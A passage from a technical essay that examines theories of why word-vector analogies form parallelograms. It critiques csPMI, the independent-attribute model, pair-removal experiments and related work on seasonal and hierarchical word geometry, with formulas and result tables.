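‖e‖² = (sum of the four squared sides) − (sum of the two squared diagonals).

The points form a parallelogram exactly when the offset error is zero. In the example, the squared sides sum to 2 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 24 and the squared diagonals sum to 16 + 4 = 20. The difference, 4, is the square of the offset error, so the error has length 2. Replacing each squared distance with its formula in terms of counts gives a test that needs only ten co-occurrence probabilities, one for each of the six pairs of words and one for each of the four words with itself. This test would replace coplanarity, which involves the words' whole rows.

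Ten numbers can replace the thousands of context words used in the ratio condition only because of the assumption about context vectors.

### Context vectors as scaled copies

If c(w) = λv(w) for every word and SGNS fits its table exactly, the table equals λVVᵀ, where V is the matrix of word vectors. λVVᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues, but PMI tables from real text have many. The context vectors therefore cannot be scaled copies of the word vectors when the fit is exact, however many dimensions the vectors have. Assuming that the context vectors span the space causes no comparable problem.

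Fixed phrases show the conflict clearly. With five context words on each side, *Los* makes up about a tenth of the neighbours of *Angeles*, because nearly every *Angeles* has a *Los* in front of it. Most uses of *Los* in English are followed by *Angeles*, so suppose *Angeles* also makes up a tenth of the neighbours of *Los*. The pair's csPMI is then 2 log 0.1 = −4.6. If each word makes up only 1% of its own neighbours, 2 log ρ is −9.2, and λ times the squared distance would be −9.2 + 4.6 = −4.6, but a squared distance cannot be negative. Avoiding this would require another *Los* within five words of almost every *Los*.

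Ethayarajh and colleagues first defended the assumption by appealing to how SGNS is trained. It updates both sets of vectors from the same word pairs, so they argued that every inner product, not only the dot product, should be the same whichever of the two words serves as the context. Only a uniform scaling meets this condition. They concede that the restriction does not follow from any property of the table itself. In the revision, they reach the same conclusion by a different argument.

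However, SGNS and GloVe fit only dot products, so the symmetry of the table also allows the sign flips found in the least-squares solution. Assylbekov and Takhanov reach the same form by assuming that context vectors are rotated or reflected copies of word vectors. Because p(x, y) = p(y, x), applying the transformation twice must return every vector to its starting point, so in suitable coordinates the transformation can only flip signs. Scaled copies are the special case in which no coordinate changes sign.

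When some coordinates have flipped signs, csPMI no longer measures distance. The formula gives the squared difference in the unflipped coordinates minus the squared difference in the flipped ones. This result can be negative, as it is for *Los* and *Angeles*. For vectors fitted to PMI by least squares, Allen and colleagues concluded that Euclidean distance has no obvious meaning.

An exact parallelogram still implies equal csPMI on opposite sides, provided the words share a common ρ, because equal offsets stay equal when the same coordinates change sign. But equal csPMI does not guarantee an exact parallelogram, even with the diagonals included. An offset error can have equal squared length in the flipped and unflipped coordinates, and the formula then gives zero although the offsets differ.

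### How often words occur near themselves

The evidence for a common ρ is a correlation of 0.825 between p(w, w) and p(w). This is weak support, because the two would be strongly correlated even without a common rate. If word frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly and words occurred independently of one another, p(w, w) would equal p(w)², and a word's share of its own neighbours would be its frequency, which varies enormously between words. The correlation between p(w)² and p(w) over a large vocabulary would still be about 0.90, because a few very common words dominate it.

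The theorem requires the logarithm of the rate to be nearly constant. If the rate differs from word to word, 2 log ρ becomes log ρ(x) + log ρ(y). A name that recurs throughout an article might well have ten times the rate of an adverb, which would shift the formula's value by 2.3.

The same assumptions fix the length of each word's vector:

λ‖v(y)‖² = PMI(y, y) − log k = log ρ − log p(y) − log k.

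Rarer words should therefore have longer vectors, whereas the random-walk model predicts longer vectors for common words. The formula also fails for the most common words. *The* makes up about 5% of English text, so with k = 5 the formula gives it a negative squared length unless at least a quarter of its neighbours are also *the*. Discarding most occurrences of *the* before training, as word2vec does, reduces this problem.

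Ethayarajh and colleagues use these lengths to explain why adding word vectors is a reasonable way to represent a phrase. If z = x + y, the sum lies at distance ‖y‖ from x and ‖x‖ from y, so it is closer to the word with the longer vector, which is the rarer one. The sum of *the* and *apple* should therefore resemble *apple* more than *the*. In terms of counts, a word whose vector was exactly x + y would satisfy csPMI(x, z) = log p(y) + log(kρ). Many systems deliberately give frequent words less weight when they combine vectors, but under this account addition already does so. Ethayarajh and colleagues could not test the prediction because most such phrases are not in the vocabulary.

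### Distances and noise on Wikipedia

"Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies" tests the distance formula on randomly sampled word pairs, using SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia. The correlation between squared distance and −csPMI was 0.502, so a linear function of csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. Scaling the vectors to length 1 left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.514, even though the formula applies to unscaled vectors and makes specific predictions about their lengths. Any reasonable measure of association would probably correlate with distance to some extent, and the paper doesn't report the correlation for plain PMI.

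The formula also assumes an exact fit. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that, ignoring coplanarity, the fit matters only for a few cells of the table. N word pairs involve N² + 2N of the table's billions of cells, which is 8 for a single analogy (two pairs) and 2,600 for a relation with 50 pairs.

To measure the errors, they sampled word pairs from Wikipedia and compared v(x)·c(y) with PMI(x, y) − log k. The differences were roughly normally distributed around zero, and their variance fell as the pairs became more frequent. This would be expected because the SGNS training sum weights frequent pairs more heavily. The paper makes the stronger assumption that the variance approaches zero as a pair's count grows. But if the vectors have too few dimensions, errors can remain no matter how much text is used.

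Some of the measured noise probably comes from the PMI estimates rather than the vectors. Under Fan's approximation, an estimate based on 19 occurrences is uncertain by about 0.23, compared with 0.02 for one based on 3,400.

### Does equal csPMI predict accuracy?

If a relation's offsets are all equal, its word pairs must all have the same csPMI. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore calculated the variance of csPMI within each of the 14 relations in the Google set and compared it with the accuracy of vector arithmetic, choosing answers from the 100,000 most frequent words. Here are their figures, ordered by accuracy:

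| Relation | Median pair count | Mean csPMI | csPMI variance | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 3,436.5 | −9.8 | 0.35 | 95.4 |
| Capitals of the world | 980 | −9.3 | 0.50 | 93.2 |
| Nationality adjectives | 3,147 | −10.7 | 1.65 | 91.8 |
| Plural nouns | 342.5 | −11.8 | 0.59 | 87.7 |
| Comparatives | 194.5 | −15.1 | 1.16 | 87.2 |
| Family | 1,855 | −11.2 | 2.90 | 83.6 |
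| Superlatives | 100.5 | −15.6 | 2.69 | 75.7 |
| Cities and states | 4,483 | −10.1 | 2.98 | 74.4 |
| Plural verbs | 180 | −14.7 | 2.14 | 74.0 |
| Present participles | 334 | −14.5 | 2.97 | 66.3 |
| Past tenses | 444 | −14.8 | 1.02 | 65.1 |
| Opposites | 49 | −15.6 | 3.00 | 55.4 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 46 | −17.5 | 1.99 | 50.0 |
| Currencies | 19 | −15.9 | 4.01 | 9.2 |

The correlation between variance and accuracy is negative (−0.70), as the theory predicts. But the variance shows only whether the offsets have equal lengths, and would be the same if they pointed in random directions. The paper does not test the other pair of sides of the parallelogram, such as *man*–*king* and *woman*–*queen*, or whether the four words are coplanar.

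Frequency could also produce this correlation. Rare pairs have noisier vectors, which should lower accuracy, and noisier counts, which raise the variance of csPMI. In the table, accuracy correlates at 0.75 with the logarithm of the median pair count, slightly more strongly than with csPMI variance. Currencies have the lowest count and the highest variance, so they strongly influence both figures. Without them, the correlation is 0.68 for frequency and −0.57 for variance.

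Frequency does not seem to be the whole explanation, however. Its correlation with csPMI variance is only −0.41, and the correlation between variance and accuracy is still −0.65 after controlling for frequency. For example, cities and states have the highest median count but also a high variance, and their accuracy is nearly 20 points below that of the world's capitals, whose pairs are less than a quarter as common. Past tenses are an exception to the link between variance and accuracy, with a low variance and a moderate count but an accuracy of only 65%.

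A third possible cause is the closeness of b and b*. Linzen found that questions are easier when the two are close, as did Rogers and colleagues, and a high mean csPMI should indicate this closeness. Mean csPMI correlates with accuracy at 0.68. When it is held constant, the correlation between csPMI variance and accuracy is −0.62. The variance therefore probably carries some information of its own, but 14 relations are too few to separate three overlapping causes with any confidence. A better test would compare individual analogies within a relation, matched for pair count and closeness.

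Ethayarajh and colleagues see further support in the order of the relations' mean csPMI values. From highest to lowest, the relations run from geography to verbs to adjectives, with currencies as the main outlier. Plain PMI shows no such progression, so they conclude that analogies correspond to csPMI and not to PMI. But csPMI contains the logarithm of the pair's probability twice, and its mean correlates at 0.89 with the logarithm of the median pair count. The progression may therefore reflect little more than texts mentioning countries with their capitals more often than adjectives with their adverbs.

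### Why some analogies fail

Ethayarajh and colleagues give two reasons why a sensible analogy can fail. The first is that words have several senses. The counts for *high* include *high school* and *high street*, which have nothing to do with *low*. These reduce the share of *low* among the neighbours of *high*, and so reduce the csPMI of the pair. "*Open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*" makes sense, but all four words have many senses, so the csPMIs of the two pairs would match only by luck.

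The other reason is that two pairs with the same relation may not have similar csPMI in a particular corpus. Small changes in how often two words occur together matter more for rare pairs. If a currency and its country occur together 9 times instead of 19, their csPMI falls by about 1.5. For a typical well-known capital and its country, ten fewer co-occurrences would lower their csPMI by only 0.006.

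Sampling error alone is unlikely to account for the variance among the currencies. At the median count of 19, it contributes a variance of about 4/19 = 0.21, and the observed variance is 4.01. Many of the pairs could be much rarer than the median and so have more sampling error, but texts also differ in how they mention money. An article may name the Danish krone in full and then write only *krone*, and many countries call their currency the *dollar*. Those differences would remain in a larger corpus.

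Both reasons concern the counts of the related pairs themselves, but Korchinski and colleagues note that analogies persist even when all such pairs, including *king* with *queen*, are removed from the corpus. Removing a pair makes its csPMI minus infinity, so the offsets must stay similar because of the words' co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary.

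## Words described by independent attributes

If the vectors for *king* and *queen* keep their positions in a corpus where the two words never occur together, the information about sex must come from other words. Korchinski and colleagues propose a model of text in which this happens. The model treats each word as a list of m yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female or plural, and the chance that two words occur together depends only on their attributes. *Queen* differs from *king* in one attribute, female, and *woman* differs from *man* in the same one.

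### How attributes determine co-occurrence

Let αₖ(w) be +1 if the word w has attribute k and −1 if it does not. Each attribute multiplies the probability of co-occurrence by a factor of its own:

p(w, χ) / (p(w) p(χ)) = F₁ · F₂ · … · Fₘ,

where Fₖ depends only on αₖ(w) and αₖ(χ). In the simplest case, words with the attribute make up half of all text. Fₖ is then 1 + sₖ if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − sₖ if they differ. The number sₖ, between 0 and 1, is the attribute's strength. At a strength of 0.5 the two factors are 1.5 and 0.5, so words that agree occur together three times as often as words that differ.

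Most attributes are rarer than that. If words with the attribute make up a share p of the text, and q = p/(1 − p), the factor is 1 + s when both words have it, 1 − qs when one does and 1 + q²s when neither does. These values keep the probabilities consistent with each word's overall frequency. If royal words make up 1% of text and s = 0.5, two royal words occur together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, and the factor for two non-royal words is almost exactly 1. Korchinski and colleagues keep s at or below 1, so sharing an attribute can at most double the probability. That limit looks too low for a word like *crown*, which may be dozens of times as common near *king* as near *man*. It isn't mathematically necessary, because for a rare attribute s can rise to 1/q before any probability turns negative.

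When we divide p(χ|*woman*) by p(χ|*man*), the factors for every attribute except female cancel, leaving F(χ, female)/F(χ, not female). This ratio depends on the context word but not on whether the pair is royal. The ratio for *queen* and *king* therefore equals the ratio for *woman* and *man* for every χ, so the ratio condition holds and the ratio residual is zero.

### Four words and two attributes

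Take only the attributes royal and female, both with strength 0.5. The factors give the following ratios p(w, χ)/(p(w)p(χ)), with the context words across the top:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| queen | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| man | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| woman | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| king − queen | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
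| man − woman | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

*King* and *woman* differ in both attributes, so their ratio is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two offsets in the last rows are not equal, and the cosine between them is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Changing the sex of a royal word has a large effect in royal contexts, where the ratios are already high, and a small effect elsewhere.

PMI is the logarithm of these ratios. It replaces 2.25, 0.75 and 0.25 with 0.81, −0.29 and −1.39, and both offsets become

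(1.10, −1.10, 1.10, −1.10).

The number 1.10 is log 3. In every column, changing the sex of the word multiplies or divides the ratio by three, whatever the ratio was before. Taking logarithms turns this constant factor into a constant difference. We need this step because independent influences multiply probabilities, but word vectors can only be added or subtracted.

### Why the logarithm has so few dimensions

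The upper left quarter of the table of ratios is 1.5 times the small table with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and the upper right quarter is 0.5 times the same table. A third attribute would replace every cell with a two-by-two block in the same way. This construction is called a Kronecker product, and its eigenvectors are products of the small tables' eigenvectors. With m attributes that each cover half the text, the full table has one eigenvector for each possible set of attributes, with eigenvalue 2ᵐ times the product of the strengths in that set.

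For the four words, the eigenvalues are 4 for the constant eigenvector, 2 each for royal and female, and 1 for the product of royal and female. The product is +1 for *queen* and *man* and −1 for *king* and *woman*. A coordinate like this breaks the parallelogram because it changes by −2 from *queen* to *king* but by +2 from *woman* to *man*. If we build word vectors from all four eigenvectors, the point *king* − *man* + *woman* is 2 units from *queen* but only 1.73 from *king* and from *woman*. If we leave out the product, the point is exactly at *queen*.

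Vectors fitted to the raw ratios therefore work only if each individual attribute has a larger eigenvalue than any product of attributes. Three attributes with strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 violate this condition, since the product of the first two has strength 0.72, which is larger than the third attribute's 0.1. Korchinski and colleagues conclude that the raw ratios give nearly perfect analogies only when all strengths are small and similar and the vectors have at most m + 1 dimensions.

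Taking logarithms removes the products altogether. The logarithm of a single factor is δₖ + γₖαₖ(w)αₖ(χ), where γₖ = ½ log[(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)] and δₖ = ½ log(1 − sₖ²), so

PMI(w, χ) = δ + γ₁α₁(w)α₁(χ) + … + γₘαₘ(w)αₘ(χ),

with δ the sum of the δₖ. Every row of the PMI table is a combination of m + 1 fixed rows, one of them constant and one for each attribute. The rank is thus at most m + 1, against 2ᵐ for the raw ratios. With eight attributes, that is 9 instead of 256. Rarer attributes add terms that depend on one of the two words alone, and these don't raise the limit.

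Each eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is likewise a constant plus a weighted sum of attribute values. A word's vector must then have the form

v(w) = u₀ + α₁(w)u₁ + … + αₘ(w)uₘ,

where the vectors u are the same for all words. *King* − *man* equals 2u for the attribute royal, and so does *queen* − *woman*. The parallelogram is exact for any strengths. It is exact even with fewer than m dimensions, although some words then coincide. A single dimension that encodes royalty gives *king* and *queen* the same vector.

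Freyaldenhoven found that the logarithm has the opposite effect, raising the rank, when text is generated from a mixture of topics. The two results are compatible because a mixture adds probabilities, while independent attributes multiply them. How much the logarithm helps on real text therefore depends on which structure is more common there.

The argument also allows attributes with more than two values. In an appendix, Korchinski and colleagues add a neutral value for words such as *table*, which are neither male nor female. This adds an eigenvector that separates neutral words from the others. The contrast between male and female stays the same to a first approximation. PMI is still a sum with one term per attribute, so the parallelograms remain exact.

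### Tests on Wikipedia and on simulated words

Korchinski and colleagues ran the Google analogies on vectors made from the co-occurrence table of the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia. They factorized either the raw ratios or the logarithm of the ratios plus 0.01. Adding 0.01 gives empty cells the value −4.6 instead of minus infinity. They then repeated the test on simulated vocabularies of 256 words with eight attributes, whose strengths they drew at random.

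In both cases the logarithm did better than the raw ratios. On Wikipedia, its accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off. In the simulation it reached 100% at eight dimensions, one for each attribute, whatever the strengths were. The raw ratios gave perfect scores only when the strengths were nearly identical and the vectors included whole groups of eigenvectors, such as all those for single attributes or all those for products of two attributes. With strengths spread between 0 and 1, their accuracy peaked and then fell as more eigenvectors for products were added.

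The agreement supports the model, but the logarithm may do better on Wikipedia for another reason. A pair like *Los* and *Angeles* occurs together hundreds or thousands of times as often as expected by chance, and such large values dominate any least-squares fit to the raw ratios. Taking logarithms shrinks them, which should help whether or not attributes act independently.

The eigenvalues of the raw ratios from Wikipedia are spread over a wide range. Those of the simulated table fall into separate groups if the strengths are similar, and have a broad, roughly log-normal distribution if the strengths vary a lot, as we would expect of products of many random factors. The simulated PMI table is less realistic. Without noise, it has at most one negative eigenvalue, whereas about half the eigenvalues of a real PMI table are negative.

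Random noise could account for many of the negative eigenvalues, since it produces eigenvalues on both sides of zero. Large negative eigenvalues would need attributes that make a word appear more often near words that lack the attribute. Grammar may supply some of these attributes, because an adjective stands next to a noun more often than next to another adjective. Negative strengths would not harm the analogies, because the formula for PMI stays the same and the context vectors take the opposite sign along those attributes.

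#### Noise

Real counts deviate from any such formula, so Korchinski and colleagues added independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every cell of the PMI table. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric n × n table of noise is about 2σ√n, while an attribute that divides the vocabulary in half has the eigenvalue γn. With 10,000 words, σ = 1 and an attribute strength of 0.5, the noise's largest eigenvalue is about 200 and the attribute's is about 5,500. The noise in a single cell is typically almost twice as large as the attribute's contribution of 0.55, but only the attribute has a consistent pattern across the table. In the simulations, accuracy remained excellent even at σ near 1. It declined only when the number of dimensions reached about √n/σ, because the vectors then included too many eigenvectors that contained only noise.

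This is close to Arora and colleagues' argument that compression removes noise. They had to assume that the noise is not aligned with the word vectors, whereas here independence between cells guarantees it. Independent noise is also the easiest kind to remove. Words about ruling, however, deviate together, because they favour *king* over *queen* but not *man* over *woman*. In the attribute model, they add a product of royal and female to the PMI table, which a larger vocabulary does not average out.

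#### A vocabulary with gaps

No language has a word for every combination of attributes. To test whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, which give 4,096 possible words, and kept a random 15% of them, or about 600. This left just over 2% of the cells in the co-occurrence table, to which they added noise with σ = 0.1. Analogies still worked very well when the word vectors had 12 or more dimensions. They argue that this is because a random sample preserves the attribute eigenvectors as long as it contains many more words than there are attributes.

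Without noise, the parallelograms among the remaining words stay exact even if the deleted words are not chosen at random, because each remaining row loses only the deleted columns and is still a sum of attribute terms. With noise, deleting words can weaken an attribute relative to the noise. If only 100 of 10,000 words carry an attribute and it is neutral for the rest, its eigenvalue at strength 0.5 is about 55, well below the noise level of 200 in the example above. Relations that concern few words, such as countries and their currencies, should therefore be harder than singular and plural or male and female. The low scores for currencies are consistent with this, though the rarity of those words may also contribute.

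### Removing the related pairs from the corpus

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) reported the evidence that first suggested such a collective explanation. They asked whether pairs such as *Lisbon* and *Portugal* have to appear together in the training text for a program to learn the relation between capitals and countries. For each relation, they made new versions of a corpus of web text and trained word2vec on each version, using CBOW with 300 dimensions and a window of ten. The base corpus had about 106 million sentences, and they trained 184 sets of vectors in all.

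In the first version, they removed every sentence that contained both words of any listed pair. This also makes the words themselves rarer, so in the second version they put back two sentences for each one removed, each containing one of the two words. The wide versions went further and removed every sentence with any two words from the relation's whole list, such as *Lisbon* and *Spain*. These are the percentages of questions that 3CosAdd answered correctly:

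| Relation | Original corpus | Pairs removed | Pairs replaced | Wide removal | Wide replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 61.7 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Currencies | 8.7 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Cities and states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Family | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
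| Nationality adjectives | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| Average, six Google relations | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Average, 20 BATS relations | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that sentences containing the related pairs are not the main source of the regularity. The conclusion is sound, since most of the accuracy survives in every Google relation. Analogies don't depend on direct co-occurrence, but it does contribute something. The paper describes the loss as marginal, which is too mild for some relations. After replacement, accuracy fell by a third for the capitals of the world and by almost half for cities and states. On Wikipedia the average for the Google relations fell from 59.0% to 52.0% with CBOW and from 60.0% to 48.2% with skip-gram.

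Some of the loss comes from the experiment's design, which deleted the sentences with *Spain* and *Madrid* but kept those with *Spain* and *Barcelona*, giving the wrong cities an advantage. After removal, *Barcelona* and *Valencia* became the top two answers to "*Australia* is to *Canberra* as *Spain* is to what?", and *Madrid* came fifth. Some of the loss also comes from the words becoming rarer. Wide removal cut the score for names and occupations (*Plato*, *philosopher*) from 45.1% to 12.0%, but with replacement sentences the score was 34.9%.

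Accuracy on the family relation fell much more under wide removal than when only pairs were removed. The relation's list includes *he*, *she*, *his* and *her*, so wide removal deletes the sentences in which *king* occurs with *he* or *his*, which are among the best evidence that a king is male. Even so, about 70% of the answers remained correct. Other contexts, such as names and titles, must have supplied the information.

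A few relations improved slightly, and opposites like *before* and *after* improved a lot. Their accuracy rose from 27.6% to 35.1% with wide replacement, and on Wikipedia from 29.4% to 44.6% with wide removal. These words are so common that the wide version of the web corpus lost 42 million sentences, about 40% of the total, and it is hard to tell which change in the text caused the improvement.

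Chiang and colleagues also tested whether removing the sentences that linked a pair of words did more harm when the pair had often occurred together. For each question, they compared the fall in the correct answer's rank with how often the pairs occurred relative to their individual words. The correlation was weak, averaging 0.11, with the highest value for family (0.32) and a slightly negative one for well-known capitals. They suggest that vectors record features of individual words, so the vector for *Madrid* still reflects a busy European city with government buildings after the sentences linking it to *Spain* are removed.

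#### What the model predicts

In the attribute model, sentences containing both *king* and *queen* affect two of the table's n² cells. Removing all pairs of words that differ only in sex affects one cell in each row. Korchinski and colleagues set these cells to zero in the PMI table and show that the change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors, because its size grows at most like √n while the attribute eigenvalues grow like n.

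For attributes that each cover half the text, we can calculate the effect of removal exactly. Every such pair has the same PMI, c, before removal, so setting these cells to zero subtracts c times a table that links each word to its partner. The attribute values and their products are also eigenvectors of that table, so removal changes the eigenvalues by c or −c and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. With eight attributes of strength 0.5, each attribute has an eigenvalue of 141 and c is 2.1, so the eight leading eigenvectors remain the same and the parallelograms in eight dimensions remain exact. Even if we put −4.6 in the emptied cells, to represent words that never occur together, the eigenvalues change by less than 5%.

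On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found only a minimal loss of accuracy when they removed the pairs of each relation from the table. In the simulation, analogies that involved the affected attribute did about as well as the others. The size of the losses that Chiang and colleagues found is harder to explain. Thousands of words are male or female but only a few dozen are closely tied to Spain, so removing pairs should reduce accuracy more for capitals than for family words. Their results showed this difference, but accuracy fell very little for pairs of countries and nationality adjectives, such as *Spain* and *Spanish*, which also depend on ties to one country.

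#### Theories based on direct pair counts

The same example shows where an account based on pair frequencies goes wrong. With an exact fit, the squared distance between *king* and *queen* is PMI(*king*, *king*) + PMI(*queen*, *queen*) − 2 PMI(*king*, *queen*). In the model with eight attributes, this is 2 × 3.24 − 2 × 2.15, or 2.2, which is correct. If we set PMI(*king*, *queen*) to zero, the formula gives 6.5, but the actual squared distance between the eight-dimensional vectors only rises from 2.20 to 2.23.

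The formula behind csPMI holds when the vectors reproduce every cell of the matrix. When there are far fewer dimensions than words, the distance between two vectors depends on their words' co-occurrences with the whole vocabulary, and the count of how often the two words occur together is only one of thousands that affect it. In ordinary text this count is usually consistent with the others, which would explain why csPMI correlates with distance and accuracy even though it does not determine either.

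The paraphrase account has a similar problem. It compares windows that contain *king* and *woman* with windows that contain *man* and *queen*. Wide removal deletes all sentences with either pair, which leaves almost nothing to compare, but most of the family analogies still hold. We should expect this from the algebra, in which the joint probabilities of these pairs cancel.

### Does independence explain the ratio condition?

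A sceptic could say that independence is the ratio condition under another name. For the words themselves, this is nearly true. Suppose that switching an attribute on multiplies p(χ|w) by a factor hₖ(χ) that does not depend on the word's other attributes. This is the ratio condition, applied to every attribute. Starting from a word with no attributes, w₀, and switching them on one after another, we get

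p(χ|w) = p(χ|w₀) × the product of hₖ(χ) over all the attributes that w has.

So if all combinations of attributes exist, the ratio condition is equivalent to the independence of attributes. Taking logarithms of this equation already gives a rank of at most m + 1 and exact parallelograms.

Korchinski and colleagues add an account of the context words. In their model, hₖ(χ) depends only on whether χ has the attribute. This claim is too strong to be right in detail, because it implies that *she*, *dress* and *Elizabeth*, if all three count as female, have exactly the same ratio between *woman* and *man*. Allowing attributes to come in degrees would relax it. The useful part of the claim is that thousands of context words share the attributes of the words in an analogy, which is why noise, missing words and missing pairs do so little harm. They would do more harm to an analogy if its four words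 only happened to satisfy the ratio condition.

The model doesn't explain why attributes should act independently. To support describing words by attributes, Korchinski and colleagues cite two psychology studies. Rumelhart and Abrahamson's 1973 study of analogies is relevant because its parallelogram rule predicted people's answers. The lists of features that Ken McRae and colleagues collected from people in 2005 for living and nonliving things show that people can describe a *dog* or a *chair* by its properties. Neither study shows that a word's properties independently influence which words appear near it in text, and Korchinski and colleagues did not use the lists to predict any co-occurrence counts. The strengths in their simulations are random numbers, not measurements of attributes such as royalty or sex.

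Testing independence on text requires measuring whether the effect of one attribute changes with another. For a single analogy, this measurement is the ratio residual, so independence is about as well supported as the ratio condition, for which existing measurements are mixed. The exact model also predicts that *queen* is the nearest word to *king* − *man* + *woman* even when the query words (*king*, *man* and *woman*) are allowed as answers. In Linzen's tests, the nearest word was almost always one of the query words, so real words must differ from their partners in more ways than the model allows.

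The collective part of the theory is better supported. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, 2025) found that the leading directions in vectors trained on Wikipedia correspond to recognisable topics, which the models learn one at a time. In 2026 the group that proposed the attribute model traced one pattern to the words that produce it.

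### Seasons, senses and family trees

Some attributes, such as the time of year, vary continuously. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Two months occur together more often the closer they are in the calendar, and word vectors for the months form a circle in the right order. The paper explains this with a model in which each seasonal word is most common around a particular date. Averaged over the year, the PMI of two words then depends only on the time between their dates, and the leading eigenvectors of a table of these PMI values are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year.

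Karkada and colleagues then took a co-occurrence table of 25,000 Wikipedia words and set the values for all pairs of months to chance level. Vectors of 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle, and their inner products came close to the removed values. To find which words carried the information, they built a much smaller table from the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again without information about pairs of months. The months still came out in the right order, but not when the number words from *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words. Adding more words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones. This is the clearest demonstration that vectors can recover a relation from words outside it, because it identifies words that are sufficient to recover the order of the months.

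An appendix combines seasons with yes-or-no attributes. If seasons and attributes influence co-occurrence independently, PMI is the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part, and each eigenvector belongs to one part or the other. The word vectors can then form a circle from the seasons and parallelograms from the attributes, in directions at right angles to each other.

#### Words with several senses

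*May* did not fit on the circle because it is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the main directions. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the attribute model has the same difficulty with *bank*, which has more than one meaning, because the model gives each word a single list of attributes.

The neighbours of an ambiguous word are a mixture of the neighbours of its senses, and the logarithm of a mixture is not a sum of attribute terms. Suppose that 20% of the occurrences of *queen* in a lower-cased corpus refer to the rock band, and that *guitar* is 100 times as common near the band's name as near the title. *Guitar* is then about 21 times as common near *queen* as it would be if the word had only its royal sense, which adds 3.0 to the residual. The residual does not change for a context word that is equally common near both senses. These deviations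 are systematic because all words related to music shift together. A language model that reads the surrounding sentence can separate the senses. When Karkada and colleagues gave the model Gemma 2 2B the phrase "The month of the year is" before each month, *May* moved back towards its place on the circle.

#### Attributes inside attributes

Independent attributes can be combined freely, but many categories are nested. For example, the distinction between birds and fish applies to animals but not to plants. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, replace the list of attributes with a position in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree by the relation "is a kind of". They assume that PMI depends only on the number of steps between two words in the tree, and find that average PMI on Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially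 with the number of steps.

For a regular tree in which every category splits in two, Nava and Wyart prove that the eigenvectors are ordered from coarse distinctions to fine ones. The first depends only on level in the tree. The next separates the largest branches, such as plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They sampled many small trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared these predictions with vectors made from co-occurrence counts. The leading eigenvectors matched the predictions much better than they did when the words were shuffled. The candidate words excluded any with more than one sense, so the tests don't address ambiguity.

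Nested categories should not produce parallelograms. An analogy about kinds would need the offset from *plant* to *flower* to equal the offset from *animal* to *bird*. Nava and Wyart fitted 1.967·e^(−1.235r) to the co-occurrence of organism words r steps apart. If word vectors reproduced this formula exactly, the inner product of the two offsets would be the formula's value at four steps, minus twice its value at three, plus its value at two. Dividing by the squared length of an offset gives a cosine of 0.03, so the offsets would be almost at right angles. The offsets from *fish* to *bird* and from *tree* to *flower* would be exactly at right angles.

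This fits the poor results for such relations. On the original web corpus, Chiang and colleagues' vectors correctly answered 9.6% of the BATS questions about animals and their categories and 4.7% of those about other things and their categories, compared with 91.1% for family words. Male and female apply equally to royals, parents and actors, so the same difference recurs across many pairs, whereas the features that distinguish a *bird* from other animals have no counterpart among plants.

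## How the number of dimensions and the course of training affect analogies

Word vectors have a few hundred dimensions, far fewer than an exact fit to the PMI table can require. Under plain least squares they keep only the table's leading eigenvectors, so whether an analogy works can depend on where its eigenvectors rank. One gap that Korchinski and colleagues listed in the argument from the ratio condition is that it does not establish how many dimensions are needed or whether some analogies emerge before others.

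### What truncation removes

In the four-word example with the attributes royal and female, vectors built from the raw ratios stop forming a parallelogram once they include the eigenvector for the product of the two attributes. Word vectors scale each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue λ, so the cosine between the offsets *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman* is

(λ_female − λ_product) / (λ_female + λ_product).

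With eigenvalues of 2 and 1, the cosine is 1/3, an angle of 71 degrees. (The angle was 53 degrees for offsets between rows of the table, which weight eigenvectors by λ rather than √λ.) Truncation therefore helps if it keeps the eigenvectors for the attributes and removes those for their products, but it destroys the analogy if it also removes the eigenvector for female.

### Lost signal and added noise

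A real table also contains sampling error, which is a second reason to use fewer dimensions. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, assume that the corpus gives a true table of rank r plus independent errors with standard deviation σ. They compare d-dimensional vectors from the noisy table with r-dimensional vectors from the true table. Rotating an embedding changes nothing of interest, so they compare only inner products. Their loss is the square root of the summed squared differences between these inner products over all n² pairs of words.

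The trade-off is easiest to see if every eigenvector has equal weight. The expected loss is then at most about the square root of

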